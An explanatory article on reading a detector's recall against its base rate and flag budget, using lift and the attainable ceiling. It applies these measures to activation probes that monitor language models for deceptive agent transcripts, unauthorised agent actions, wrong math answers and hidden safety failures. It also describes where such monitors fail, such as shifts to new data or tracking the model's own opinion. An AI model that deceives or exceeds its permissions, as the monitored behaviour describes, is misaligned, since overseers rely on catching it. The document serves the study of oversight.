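# Reading a detector's recall against its base rate and flag budget: lift over random sampling and the attainable ceiling

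## Base rate, flag budget, recall and lift: the quantities and how they are linked

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the fraction of true cases that a detector finds. It is hard to interpret alone. A detector that flags every item has a recall of 100%, while one that may flag only 100 items in a population with 200 true cases cannot have a recall above 50%. To judge a recall figure, a reader needs to know how common the true cases are (the base rate) and how many items the detector flagged (the flag budget). These two numbers determine how many true cases a random sample of the same size would catch on average, and how many a perfect detector could catch.

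The question comes up when someone can score many items but examine only a few. Shmueli (2019), in *Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications*, contrasts this situation with other uses of a score. A bank decides on every loan application. An emergency department ranks its patients but eventually treats them all. A hiring committee with time for only ten interviews uses just the top of its ranking, so errors in the order of the remaining candidates don't affect whom it interviews.

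The monitoring of language models is a recent case. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally for each word or piece of a word. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation at one layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and averages the result over the text to get a score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such probes add little computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations, whereas having a second, comparably capable model read every conversation could double the computation. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), tens to hundreds of labelled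 examples are enough to train a probe.

Reviewing a flag takes more resources than raising one, so detectors are given a flag budget. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the monitoring system that OpenAI described in October 2026 first screens most activity with activation probes. An AI reviewer reads what the probes flag, and an investigating agent takes up whatever the reviewer finds suspicious. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity the probes did not flag, to find what they missed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months, and that only about 1,000 conversations went to staff for review.

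### Four counts and one identity

Suppose a detector scores N items, of which H are positive, meaning they have the property sought. Reviewers take the K items with the highest scores, and h of these are positive. Every quantity below comes from these four counts.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts of an AI agent's work are deceptive. Probe A flags 100 transcripts, 80 of them deceptive. Probe B flags 1,000, of which 160 are deceptive.

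| Quantity | Meaning | Formula | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, π | fraction of all items that are positive | H/N | 2% | 2% |
| Flag budget, b | fraction of all items that the detector flags | K/N | 1% | 10% |
| Recall, R | fraction of positives that it flags | h/H | 40% | 80% |
| Precision, P | fraction of flagged items that are positive | h/K | 80% | 16% |
| False positive rate, F | fraction of negatives that it flags | (K − h)/(N − H) | 0.2% | 8.6% |

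The false positive rate and the flag budget are easy to confuse because their values are close when positives are rare. They have different denominators, and converting one into the other requires the base rate and the recall: b = πR + (1 − π)F.

Recall and precision have the same numerator, h, and this ties them together. Multiply recall by the base rate and H cancels, leaving h/N. Multiply precision by the flag budget and K cancels, leaving h/N again. So

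Rπ = Pb.

Both sides are the fraction of all items that are positive and flagged, which is 0.8% for probe A and 1.6% for probe B. Any three of the four quantities fix the fourth. The identity also helps when a paper omits some of them. Rearranged, it gives R/P = b/π = K/H, so a recall of 80% with a precision of 16% means five flags for every positive in the data, even if the paper states no counts. This ratio does not determine the base rate, and without that a reader cannot tell whether the flags were 10% of the traffic or half of it.

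The same counts determine what slips through. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, derive the rate of positives among the items that nobody reviewed:

π(1 − R)/(1 − b).

Before any review, 2% of the transcripts are deceptive. Reviewing probe A's flags lowers the rate among the remaining transcripts to 1.21%, and reviewing probe B's flags lowers it to 0.44%. Gulati and Wunder point out that recall and this residual rate are not independent evidence. At a given base rate and budget, each determines the other, so improvements in both should be counted as a single improvement.

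### Lift over random sampling

Now suppose the reviewers ignore the scores and draw K items at random. Each item has a chance H/N of being positive, so they can expect to find KH/N positives. Dividing by H, the total number of positives, gives the random baseline's recall, K/N, which is the flag budget b. Reviewers who read 100 random transcripts can expect to find 2 of the 200 deceptive ones, and reviewers who read 1,000 can expect to find 20.

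Lift is the detector's recall divided by the recall of that random sample, L = R/b. Probe A caught 80 transcripts where chance would give 2, a lift of 40. Probe B caught 160 where chance would give 20, a lift of 8. Dividing both sides of Rπ = Pb by bπ gives a second route to the same number:

L = R/b = P/π.

Computing lift from precision is often the practical choice, since it requires only labels for the flagged items and an estimate of the base rate. Piatetsky-Shapiro and Masand (1999), in *Estimating Campaign Benefits and Modeling Lift*, compute lift from both precision and recall. One of their tables covers an entry in KDD-Cup 97, a data-mining contest, with 150,616 records and 2,046 targets. The top tenth of the ranking held 708 targets, which gives a recall of 34.6% and a precision of 4.70%. Dividing recall by the 10% flag budget, or precision by the 1.36% base rate, gives a lift of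 3.46.

Lift depends heavily on how far down the list the reviewers go. In the same table, it is 4.38 for the top 5% of the list and 1.57 for the top half. For the whole list it is exactly 1, because flagging everything is no better than chance. So a lift reported without its flag budget is about as hard to interpret as a recall reported without one. Lift is also estimated from a finite sample, and Jiang and Zhao (2014) explain in *Some technical details on confidence intervals for LIFT measures in data mining* why simple binomial intervals around it can be wrong.

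Lift comes from targeted mailing. Powers (2015), in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, traces the lift chart to data miners who wanted to show the returns on a mail-out against the number of letters sent. Ling and Li (1998), in *Data Mining for Direct Marketing*, describe lift as already common in database marketing and show why it was attractive. In their example, mailing all 600,000 customers in a database at $0.71 each costs $426,000. If 1% of them buy, at a profit of $70 per sale, the company loses $6,000. If the company instead spends $40,000 on a model and mails the 120,000 most promising customers, 3% of whom buy, it makes $126,800. The flag budget here is 20%, the lift is 3 and the recall is 60%, so the company makes a profit even though it misses 2,400 of its 6,000 buyers. Machine learning researchers were slow to adopt lift. Shmueli reproduces a 2019 count by Sz-Wei Wu,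 who found 98 papers in the ACM Digital Library that mentioned gains or lift charts, and 57,310 that mentioned ROC curves, sensitivity, specificity or recall.

### The recall ceiling and the maximum lift

A detector cannot catch more positives than it flags, and it cannot catch more than there are. The largest possible h is therefore the smaller of K and H. Dividing by H gives the recall ceiling, the recall of a perfect detector with the same budget:

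recall ceiling = min(K, H)/H = min(1, b/π).

Dividing the ceiling by b gives the maximum lift:

maximum lift = min(1/b, 1/π) = 1/max(b, π).

Probe A has half as many flags as there are deceptive transcripts, so its ceiling is 50% and its maximum lift is 50. Probe B has more flags than there are deceptive transcripts, so its ceiling is 100%, but its maximum lift is only 10.

The same bound applies to association rules, which are statements such as "customers who buy bread also buy butter". Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues (2013), in *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules*, imagine two rules that both have a lift of 1.95. If the first item is in half of all purchases, the lift cannot exceed 2, so 1.95 is nearly perfect. If the first item is in a tenth of all purchases, the limit can be as high as 10, and 1.95 is poor. If the first item is replaced with "flagged" and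 the second with "positive", the first rule describes a detector with a budget of 50% that catches 97.5% of the positives, and the second describes one with a budget of 10% that catches 19.5%.

Piatetsky-Shapiro and Masand give the maximum lift as 1/π, which is correct only if the detector flags no more items than there are positives. If it flags more, the maximum is lower. For the KDD-Cup data, 1/π is about 74, but no ranking could have a lift above 10 for the top tenth of the list.

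Recall divided by its ceiling is the share of ceiling, S. The H in both denominators cancels:

S = h/min(K, H).

Lift divided by maximum lift gives the same value, because b cancels too. Probe A caught 80 of a possible 100 and probe B caught 160 of a possible 200. Both therefore reach 80% of their ceiling, even though their recalls differ by a factor of two and their lifts by a factor of five.

The share of ceiling equals precision when the budget is below the base rate, because min(K, H) is then K, and equals recall when the budget is above it, because min(K, H) is then H. The two figures of 80% therefore mean different things in practice. Probe A missed 120 deceptive transcripts, but a perfect detector with 100 flags would have missed 100, so 20 of the misses are due to the probe's errors and the other 100 to the small budget. Probe B missed 40, all because of its own errors, and raised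 840 false alarms. Equal shares also don't mean that the probes are equally good detectors. Probe A might catch anywhere from 80 to 200 deceptive transcripts if it flagged 1,000, so determining which probe ranks transcripts better would require comparing them at the same budget.

Recall, precision and share of ceiling are all equal when the flag budget K equals the number of positives H, which Powers calls the break-even case. Specialists in document search call the value at this point R-precision. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) explains that one fixed budget distorts comparisons between topics with very different numbers of relevant documents, and that setting each topic's budget to its own number avoids this. The method works only for evaluation after the fact, since a searcher does not know H in advance.

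Piatetsky-Shapiro and Masand used the same point to compare 26 marketing problems with different base rates. They found that a good model's lift there was usually within about 20% of the square root of 1/π. At a base rate of 2%, that is a lift of about 7, which gives a recall of about 14%. This is a rule of thumb about customers' behaviour and may not hold in other domains, but it shows how far short of the ceiling a commercially useful model can fall.

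For a single ranked list, the share of ceiling also tends to be lowest at K = H. At smaller budgets the share equals precision, which usually falls as reviewers work down the list, and at larger budgets it equals recall, which cannot fall as more items are flagged. A developer who can choose the budget can therefore raise the share without improving the detector, most easily by flagging more.

### Correcting for chance

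An extreme case makes the weakness plain. Reviewers who read a random half of the 10,000 transcripts can expect to find half of the deceptive ones. The ceiling at that budget is 100%, so their share of ceiling is 50% with no detector at all. The remedy is to subtract the random baseline from both the recall and the ceiling:

(R − b)/(recall ceiling − b).

This version is 0 for a random sample, 1 for a perfect detector and negative for a detector that does worse than chance. In terms of lift L, it is (L − 1)/(maximum lift − 1). Probe A scores 0.39/0.49, or 79.6%, and probe B scores 0.70/0.90, or 77.8%. The correction barely changes probe A's score because a random 1% of the transcripts contains only about 1% of the positives. It matters most when the budget covers a large share of the transcripts.

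At budgets above the base rate, the corrected figure is the proportion by which reviewing the flagged items lowers the rate of positives among the unflagged items. Probe B lowers that rate from 2% to 0.44%, a drop of 78%.

Powers corrects for chance differently, dividing R − b by 1 − π. This gives R − F, recall minus the false positive rate, which Powers calls informedness and statisticians know as Youden's J. The divisor 1 − π is a perfect detector's largest lead over chance across all budgets, reached when it flags exactly H items. On this measure probe A scores 39.8% and probe B 71.4%, while a perfect detector limited to 100 flags would score 50%. Unlike the version with the recall ceiling, Powers's version therefore counts a small budget against the detector. If the number of reviewers is fixed, the ceiling version is the fairer measure of the detector. If the budget is still open, informedness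 has the advantage of also reflecting how well the budget suits the base rate, though it gives the positives as a group and the negatives as a group equal weight, which may not match how much misses and false positives matter.

### The cumulative gains chart

A cumulative gains chart shows all of this for every budget at once. The horizontal axis is the flag budget, from 0 to 100%, and the vertical axis is recall. As the detector flags items from the highest score to the lowest, the curve steps up at each positive and runs level at each negative. It ends at the top right corner, where the detector has flagged every item and therefore caught every positive.

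The chart also has two reference lines. The random baseline is the diagonal, since its recall equals its budget. The perfect detector's line rises straight from the origin to 100% recall at b = π, which is a budget of 2% for the transcripts, and stays level from there. Probe A is a point at a budget of 1% and a recall of 40%, where the perfect line is at 50%. Probe B is at a budget of 10% and a recall of 80%, where the perfect line is at 100%. Lift is a point's height divided by the height of the diagonal at the same budget, and share of ceiling is its height divided by the height of the perfect line. The corrected version of that share is the point's height above the diagonal divided by the gap between the two lines.

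Microsoft's *Lift Chart*, a page of software documentation, describes a company with 10,000 customers, 1,000 of whom would respond to an advertisement, and a budget for 5,000 letters. Random mailing brings 500 responses. A perfect model gets all 1,000 responses from the first 1,000 letters, and its recall stays at 100% for the other 4,000, so no model can have a lift above 2 at that budget. The page's title also illustrates Shmueli's complaint that papers and software use "gains" and "lift" interchangeably, so a "lift chart" may plot either recall or the ratio. Powers uses the name for the plot of recall.

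The usual summary of a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, counting ties as half. It uses no threshold and therefore no budget. Gulati and Wunder prove how it relates to the gains chart:

area under the gains curve = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC.

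The area on the left is the probability that a random positive outranks an item drawn at random from the whole population. That item is also positive with probability π, in which case the probability of outranking it is 1/2. Otherwise it is negative, and the probability of outranking it is the AUROC. At a given base rate, AUROC is therefore a rescaled average of recall over all budgets that weights a budget of 80% the same as a budget of 5%.

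An average of this kind can favour the wrong detector. Shmueli constructs a list of 24 records, 12 of them positive, with an AUROC of 0.938, and then swaps two pairs of records. One swap moves a positive from rank 6 down to rank 8, and the other moves a positive from rank 16 up to rank 12. The AUROC rises to 0.951, but reviewers with time for only seven records would now find six positives instead of seven.

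## Probes for wrong answers in mathematics: when 10% recall is the best possible

Gulati and Wunder compared two detectors of wrong answers in mathematics, each of which could send 5% of a language model's answers to a reviewer. The better detector caught 48.7% of the wrong answers in one of their six settings and 10.1% in another. The 10.1% is the better result relative to what was possible, because a perfect detector would also have caught 10.1%.

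### Two scores from one judging pass

The models are Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. Each attempts the test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. A program compares the final answers with reference answers, and every wrong answer counts as a positive. The model then receives a second prompt, which contains the question and its own solution and asks whether the solution is correct, YES or NO. Both scores come from this second pass.

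The first is the model's own judgment. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Gulati and Wunder add up the probabilities of the tokens for YES, divide by the total for YES and NO, and send the answers with the lowest values to review. This fraction is much more informative than the YES or NO verdict, which only sorts answers into two groups. For Qwen on GSM8K, the fraction's AUROC is 0.873, compared with 0.582 for the verdict.

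The second score comes from a probe on the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. The probe reads each head's output at the last token of the prompt, just before the verdict. Gulati and Wunder use the training data to find the direction in each head's output that best separates right answers from wrong ones, and they keep the 32 heads with the clearest separation. A small neural network with one hidden layer turns the outputs of those heads into a score. They train the network five times from different random starting points and average the results. They use the same configuration in all six settings. Training requires about 7,000 graded answers per setting, whereas the judge's score requires none.

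### Recall against its ceiling

All six base rates are above the 5% budget, so the recall ceiling is b/π and the fraction of that ceiling a detector reaches equals its precision. The base rates and the two recalls in the table below come from Gulati and Wunder. The remaining columns describe the probe. They are calculated from the paper's figures with the formulas in the previous section and do not appear in the paper.

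| Setting | Base rate | Judge's recall | Probe's recall | Recall ceiling | Lift | Maximum lift | Share of ceiling | Share, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82.5% | 9.7 | 16.5 | 59% | 56% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 61.7% | 8.0 | 12.3 | 65% | 62% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 27.9% | 4.6 | 5.6 | 82% | 78% |
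| Gemma, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 5.1 | 5.4 | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% | 3.4 | 3.7 | 92% | 89% |
| Llama, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | about 100% | at least 99% |

Gemma gave 80 wrong answers to the 1,319 questions of GSM8K. A budget of 5% allows 66 flags, so even a perfect detector would miss 14 of the 80. The probe caught 39. Llama gave 2,208 wrong answers among the 4,466 that Gulati and Wunder analysed from MATH, where the same budget allows 223 flags. Recall there rounds to 10.1%, so at least 222 of the 223 flags were on wrong answers. Recall was therefore highest for Gemma, where it was the smallest share of its ceiling, and lowest for Llama, where it was the largest.

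The ceiling also affects how large the probe's advantage over the judge looks. On MATH, the probe raises Llama's recall by 2.1 percentage points, which is nearly the largest gain possible, because about 46 of the judge's 223 flags fell on correct answers and at most one of the probe's did. On GSM8K, the probe raises Gemma's recall by 22.5 points, the largest gain in the table, but 27 of its 66 flags still fall on correct answers. The 95% confidence interval for the probe's gain excludes zero in every setting.

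### How much of the gap comes from the base rate

The two extreme settings have similar AUROCs, 0.879 for Gemma on GSM8K and 0.865 for Llama on MATH, although one recall is almost five times the other. A simple model shows how much of that gap the base rate alone can produce. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (Tasche, 2009), a paper on credit ratings, gives the ROC curve of a score that follows one normal distribution among positives and another among negatives. If both distributions have the same spread and the AUROC is 0.87, a detector with a flag budget of 5% has a recall of 38% at a base rate of 6.1% and 9.9% at a base rate of 49.4%. Changing only the base rate therefore changes the recall by a factor of almost four.

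The remaining gap is within sampling error. The Gemma setting has only 80 wrong answers, so the 95% interval around its recall of 48.7% runs from about 38% to 60%.

In the table, Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on MATH have almost the same base rate, 17.8% and 18.4%. Their ceilings are within a percentage point of each other, so a reader can compare their recalls directly. Gemma's probe has the higher recall (25.4% against 22.7%) and the higher AUROC (0.914 against 0.813).

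Gulati and Wunder report results for each model at each of MATH's five difficulty levels. Error rates in the 15 groups range from 3.7% to 74.8%, while the probe's AUROC stays between 0.810 and 0.936. If reviewers checked 5% of the answers in each group, the highest possible recall would be 100% in the easiest group and 6.7% in the hardest. A table of recall by difficulty would then make the probe appear to fail on hard problems, even though it ranks answers there about as well as elsewhere.

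### The opposite trap

The last row doesn't prove that the detector is near-perfect either. When the budget is below the base rate π, a random sample's share of the ceiling equals the base rate, because the sample's precision is π and a perfect detector's is 1. Reviewers who picked answers at random would reach 49% of the ceiling on Llama's MATH answers and 6% on Gemma's GSM8K answers.

Here, the correction for chance is (P − π)/(1 − π), where P is the detector's precision and π is the base rate. It measures how far the detector gets from random precision to perfect precision. The judge illustrates the correction best because it falls further below the ceiling than the probe does. On Llama's MATH answers, the correction lowers the judge's share of the ceiling from 79% to about 59%. On Gemma's GSM8K answers, the share falls only from 32% to 27%.

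Even the corrected share can't be compared across settings with different base rates. In the normal-distribution model, a detector with a fixed AUROC of 0.87 scores 43% after correction at a base rate of 6.1% and 96% at a base rate of 49.4%. At the higher base rate, reviewers can fill their 5% budget from the highest-scoring tenth of the positives, where there are hardly any negatives. At the lower base rate, they have to include much lower-scoring positives to fill the same budget, and the far more numerous negatives overlap with these. The corrected share therefore measures how well reviewers' time was used in a given setting, but it does not establish that Llama's probe is better than Gemma's.

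Beating random sampling is also weak evidence for a claim about a model's internal states. Gulati and Wunder trained a detector on seven surface features of each solution, such as its number of words and digits, and it reached AUROCs between 0.717 and 0.802. On Llama's MATH answers its AUROC was 0.780, well above the 0.696 of the model's own judgment. A probe's lift over random sampling includes whatever lift a word count would have achieved.

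Label errors matter most where positives are rare. *KisMATH* (2025) checked 1,000 GSM8K test problems and found 11 with a wrong reference answer and 9 with an ambiguous question. At that rate, the full test set would contain about 15 wrong references, and a model that solves one of those problems correctly is marked wrong. Gemma has only 80 recorded errors, so a few of the probe's apparent misses could be correct answers. The grading rule for MATH is strict about notation and treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, so some answers marked wrong may be correct. Since the probe learns from labels made by the same rule, it could gain recall by recognising answers that the rule rejects.

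The ceiling also depends on how answers that reach the length limit are counted. Llama reached the limit on 534 of the 5,000 MATH problems, and Gulati and Wunder excluded those problems. If they had counted them as wrong, the base rate would have been 54.8% and the ceiling 9.1%.

### Errors that remain after review

For someone who uses the released answers, the error rate among unreviewed answers matters more than recall. This rate equals π(1 − R)/(1 − b), by Gulati and Wunder's first identity. Among Gemma's GSM8K answers, it falls from 6.1% before review to 4.7% with the judge and 3.3% with the probe. Among Llama's MATH answers, it falls from 49.4% to 47.9% with the judge and 46.8% with the probe, which is also the rate that perfect flagging would leave.

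Coming close to the ceiling therefore does little for anyone who relies on the unchecked answers. With a perfect detector, the error rate among those answers is (π − b)/(1 − b), so reviewers would have to check about 47% of Llama's answers to bring it down to 5%. For Gemma on GSM8K, the same target would take a budget of about 1%. Where half of the answers are wrong, a better model or a larger budget can reduce the error rate, but a better detector cannot if the budget stays at 5%.

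The identity also explains why the largest gain in recall does not bring the largest fall in errors. An extra point of recall removes π/(1 − b) points of residual error, which is 0.06 for Gemma on GSM8K and 0.19 for Llama. Gemma's gain of 22.5 points over the judge therefore lowers the residual rate by 1.44 points, while Llama's gain of 10.7 points lowers it by 2.01 because each point of recall represents more wrong answers.

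### AUROC as an average over budgets

By the second identity, the average recall over all budgets is π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC. For Gemma on GSM8K, this is 0.030 + 0.939 × 0.879, or 85.6%. For Llama on MATH, it is 0.247 + 0.506 × 0.865, or 68.4%. Both averages are far above the recall at a 5% budget.

For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe catches more wrong answers than the judge at a small budget, even though the judge has the higher AUROC (0.873 against 0.858) and the higher average recall (84.3% against 82.9%). The confidence interval for the difference in AUROC includes zero, so AUROC gives no reason to use a probe. At a budget of 5%, however, the probe catches 43 of 107 wrong answers and the judge catches 33. By a budget of 20%, the probe's advantage is too small to distinguish the two with these data. Shmueli cites a 2016 comparison with a similar outcome, in which the classifier with the best AUROC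 did poorly on lift at a budget of 1%.

Correcting average recall for chance removes its dependence on the base rate. A random ranking has an average recall of 50%, and a perfect one has 1 − π/2, which is 97.0% for Gemma's setting and 75.3% for Llama's. Dividing each probe's lead over random by the perfect detector's lead gives 0.76 for Gemma and 0.73 for Llama. Credit analysts call this the accuracy ratio, and Tasche proves that for continuous scores it equals 2 × AUROC − 1 whatever the base rate. So the corrected average is comparable between settings in a way that the corrected share at 5% is not. However, it also averages over budgets that nobody will use.

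*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) describes a similar measure for language models, the prediction rejection ratio. An oracle replaces a model's predictions one at a time, starting with the least certain, and the error rate falls. The ratio is the area between the score's error curve and the random curve, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the random curve. When every prediction is either right or wrong, the remaining error rate is π(1 − R), and the ratio again equals 2 × AUROC − 1. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies agents that defer when they are uncertain, stops the calculation at 50% rejection so that extreme rejection does not inflate the result. That limit is still ten times the budget in Gulati and Wunder's main comparison.

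### The same pattern in financial questions

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) provides a second case with a budget below the base rate. Its questions come from FinQA, a benchmark that requires a model to find figures in a company's filing and calculate an answer from them. Qwen3-8B gets 30.1% of the answers wrong. When 20% of the answers are reviewed, a linear probe catches 45% of the errors, the model's own true-or-false assessment catches 37%, and a random sample would catch 20%. The ceiling is about 66%, so the probe reaches about 68% of it, or 54% after correcting for chance.

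At the same budget, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B has a lower recall, 38%. But Llama gets 39.9% of its answers wrong, which lowers the ceiling to 50%, and the probe reaches 76% of that, or 60% after the correction. Its AUROC is slightly lower than that of Qwen's probe, 0.764 against 0.786. Llama's probe still reaches a larger share of its ceiling than Qwen's does, mostly because Llama makes more errors.

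Wang also looks at the answers that a model repeats in all eight fresh attempts. A user has little reason to doubt these, yet about 23% of Qwen's are wrong. Flagging the most suspicious 5% of them gives a precision of 79% and a recall of 17%, where a perfect detector could reach about 22%. At a budget of 30%, precision falls to 45% and recall rises to 60%. This budget exceeds the base rate, so a perfect detector could reach 100% recall. The probe's share of the attainable recall therefore falls from 79% to 60%, although its recall more than triples.

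One of Wang's controls, like Gulati and Wunder's word counts, is a reason to be cautious about the random baseline. A probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached an AUROC of 0.625 from surface features of the text.

### When the aim is to repair answers

A flagged question can go back to the model for a second attempt instead of to a human reviewer. In Gulati and Wunder's routing experiment, the model solves each selected GSM8K question five more times, and the majority answer replaces the original. The vote can correct wrong answers but also spoil right ones, so the benefit is the number corrected minus the number spoiled.

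The maximum now comes from an oracle, a perfect selector that is given the effect of every vote in advance. It routes only questions that the vote will repair, until none are left. The table shows both models at a budget of 10%, which uses an average of 1.5 solutions per question, compared with 6 for a vote on every question. The net repairs for the probe and for random routing are calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

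| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,308 | 1,319 |
| Wrong first answers | 229 | 77 |
| Answers that a vote on every question repairs | 120 | 19 |
| Answers that a vote on every question spoils | 28 | 7 |
| Questions routed at a budget of 10% | 130 | 131 |
| Net repairs, random routing | 9 | 1 |
| Net repairs, probe | 38 | 13 |
| Net repairs, oracle | 120 | 19 |
| Probe's share of the oracle's gain over random routing | 26% | 66% |

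The last row gives the chance-corrected share of the ceiling, calculated for repairs instead of recall. The probe improves accuracy over random routing by 2.20 percentage points for Llama and 0.89 for Gemma, but Llama's gain is a much smaller share of the gain that was possible.

Much of that difference has little to do with how well the probe finds errors. The budget covers 130 questions, and only 120 of Llama's 229 wrong answers are repairable. A detector that identified wrong answers perfectly but could not tell which of them a vote would repair would route 130 wrong answers and could expect about 68 repairs, or 53% of the oracle's gain over random routing. For Gemma, the same detector would route all 77 wrong answers, collect all 19 repairs and fill its remaining places with correct answers, very few of which the vote would spoil. That gives about 98% of the oracle's gain. The probe's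 26% for Llama and 66% for Gemma are roughly half and two thirds of what this detector would achieve. The rest of Llama's shortfall comes from using an error detector to predict whether another attempt will succeed.

This oracle curve also differs from a recall curve in that it can fall as the budget grows. Llama's accuracy under the oracle peaks at 91.7%, once 9.2% of the questions have gone to a vote. It stays there for a while, then drops to 89.5% when every question gets a vote, because the 28 answers that voting spoils come last.

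The probe's results are mixed against baselines stronger than random routing. Routing with the probe is 1.22 points more accurate than routing with the judge's score for Llama, whose judge is weak, and exactly as accurate for Gemma. The seven surface features alone gain 1.21 points over random routing for Llama and 0.59 for Gemma, more than half of the probe's gain in both cases. The experiment covers two models, one dataset and a single set of five sampled solutions per question.

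### What the probe has learned, and where it stops working

A probe trained on graded answers may have learned to detect the model's opinion of its answer, which usually agrees with the truth. To separate the two, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected correct answers that a model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu took the average difference in activations between correct and wrong answers in one subject, either mathematics or film trivia, and used it to rank these conflicting cases in the other. For all four models, and whichever subject the difference came from, the wrong answers that the model had endorsed tended to score as more correct than the correct answers it had rejected.

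Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that their probe could have the same weakness, but they did not test for it. The probe catches more errors than the judge at the same budget, so it cannot just be copying the judge's score. But if it relies partly on the model's opinion, it will tend to miss the wrong answers that the model believes, and recall does not show which errors were missed.

The probes also do worse on data that differ from their training data. When Gulati and Wunder trained on one dataset and tested on the other, AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.040 to 0.270. The largest drop was for Llama, whose probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.595 on MATH, compared with 0.865 for a probe trained on MATH. In five of the six cases, the judge's score, which needs no training, did better than the transferred probe. The runs on the two datasets also differed in the numerical precision of the model's weights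 and in the length limit for answers, so the change of problems may not explain all of the loss.

Other work also found that detectors do worse on a new dataset. Wang's AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 between two financial benchmarks. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), error probes trained on MATH reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on a commonsense reasoning benchmark, while probes trained on that benchmark reached 0.63 to 0.69. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes for harmful responses on one dataset and tested them on another. For one of seven models, the AUROC was 0.307, below the 0.5 expected from random ranking. Averaged over all budgets, reviewers who followed that model's ranking would find fewer harmful responses than reviewers who sampled at random.

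Gulati and Wunder recommend testing a probe on labelled answers from the intended setting before relying on it. Those answers also give the new base rate, which is needed to tell how much of a fall in recall is due to the probe. For Llama, the ceiling at a 5% budget drops from 27.9% on GSM8K to 10.1% on MATH, so recall would fall by more than half even if the probe transferred perfectly.

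## Searching for hidden failures in language models: what a lift of 2.5 or 5 is worth

It is harder to establish whether a prompt makes a language model misbehave than whether a mathematical answer is wrong, because the model's replies vary at random. A prompt that gets five safe replies may get a harmful one on the fiftieth attempt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) describes a search for such prompts on a limited budget, with main results of 2.54 and 1.87 times the yield of random selection. The largest lift in the paper, 4.98, is the least reliable because it rests on a single failure.

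### A ranking based on the text of prompts

The main data are 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark organised by risk categories from regulations and company policies. Two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered each prompt five times. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each reply and marked it as a failure if it contained harmful material or did not properly refuse a harmful task. Broadwater and Broadwater call a prompt unresolved if none of its five replies failed. In a separate run, both models answered every prompt 150 times. The positives here are hidden failures, which are unresolved prompts that failed at least once in this second run.

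The detector uses only the prompt, not the tested model's internal activations, so it is not an activation probe. Its input is an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers in which a separate OpenAI model encodes the prompt's meaning, and 35 text features such as word counts, readability and keywords. XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, learns which of these inputs are associated with failure in the five-reply run, using no results from the 150-reply run. Each prompt's score comes from a model trained without any prompt that has the same intent, so the score cannot come from matching a reworded request in the training data.

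Broadwater and Broadwater then selected the highest-scoring 10% of unresolved prompts and counted the hidden failures among them. In the table below, the first four rows and the lift are their figures, and the other rows are calculated from their counts.

| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved prompts, N | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures, H | 790 | 214 |
| Prompts selected, K | 493 | 561 |
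| Hidden failures found, h | 201 | 40 |
| Expected from random selection | 79 | 21 |
| Base rate | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Recall | 25.4% | 18.7% |
| Recall ceiling | 62.4% | 100% |
| Lift | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Maximum lift | 6.2 | 10 |
| Share of ceiling | 41% | 19% |
| Share, corrected for chance | 29% | 10% |

The recalls are further apart than they look, because Qwen has more hidden failures than the budget has places. Even a perfect ranking would miss 297 of them, while a perfect ranking for Gemma would find all 214. Gemma's lower base rate should also have made a high lift easier to reach. Under the normal-distribution model from the previous section, a detector that separates the classes as well as Qwen's does would have a lift of about 3.0 at Gemma's base rate. One plausible reason for Gemma's shortfall is that its detector had few failures to learn from, since only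 84 prompts failed in Gemma's five-reply run, compared with 771 in Qwen's.

### Simpler rankings

Random selection is a weak opponent, and several rankings that need little or no training also beat it.

| Ranking | Qwen: found | Qwen: lift | Gemma: found | Gemma: lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 65 | 0.82 | 35 | 1.64 |
| Shortest prompts first | 45 | 0.57 | 6 | 0.28 |
| Failure rate among the 20 most similar prompts | 183 | 2.31 | 39 | 1.82 |
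| Mean similarity to the 5 closest failing prompts | 190 | 2.40 | 36 | 1.68 |
| Logistic regression, embedding and text | 129 | 1.63 | 33 | 1.54 |
| XGBoost, text features only | 196 | 2.48 | 24 | 1.12 |
| XGBoost, embedding and text | 201 | 2.54 | 40 | 1.87 |
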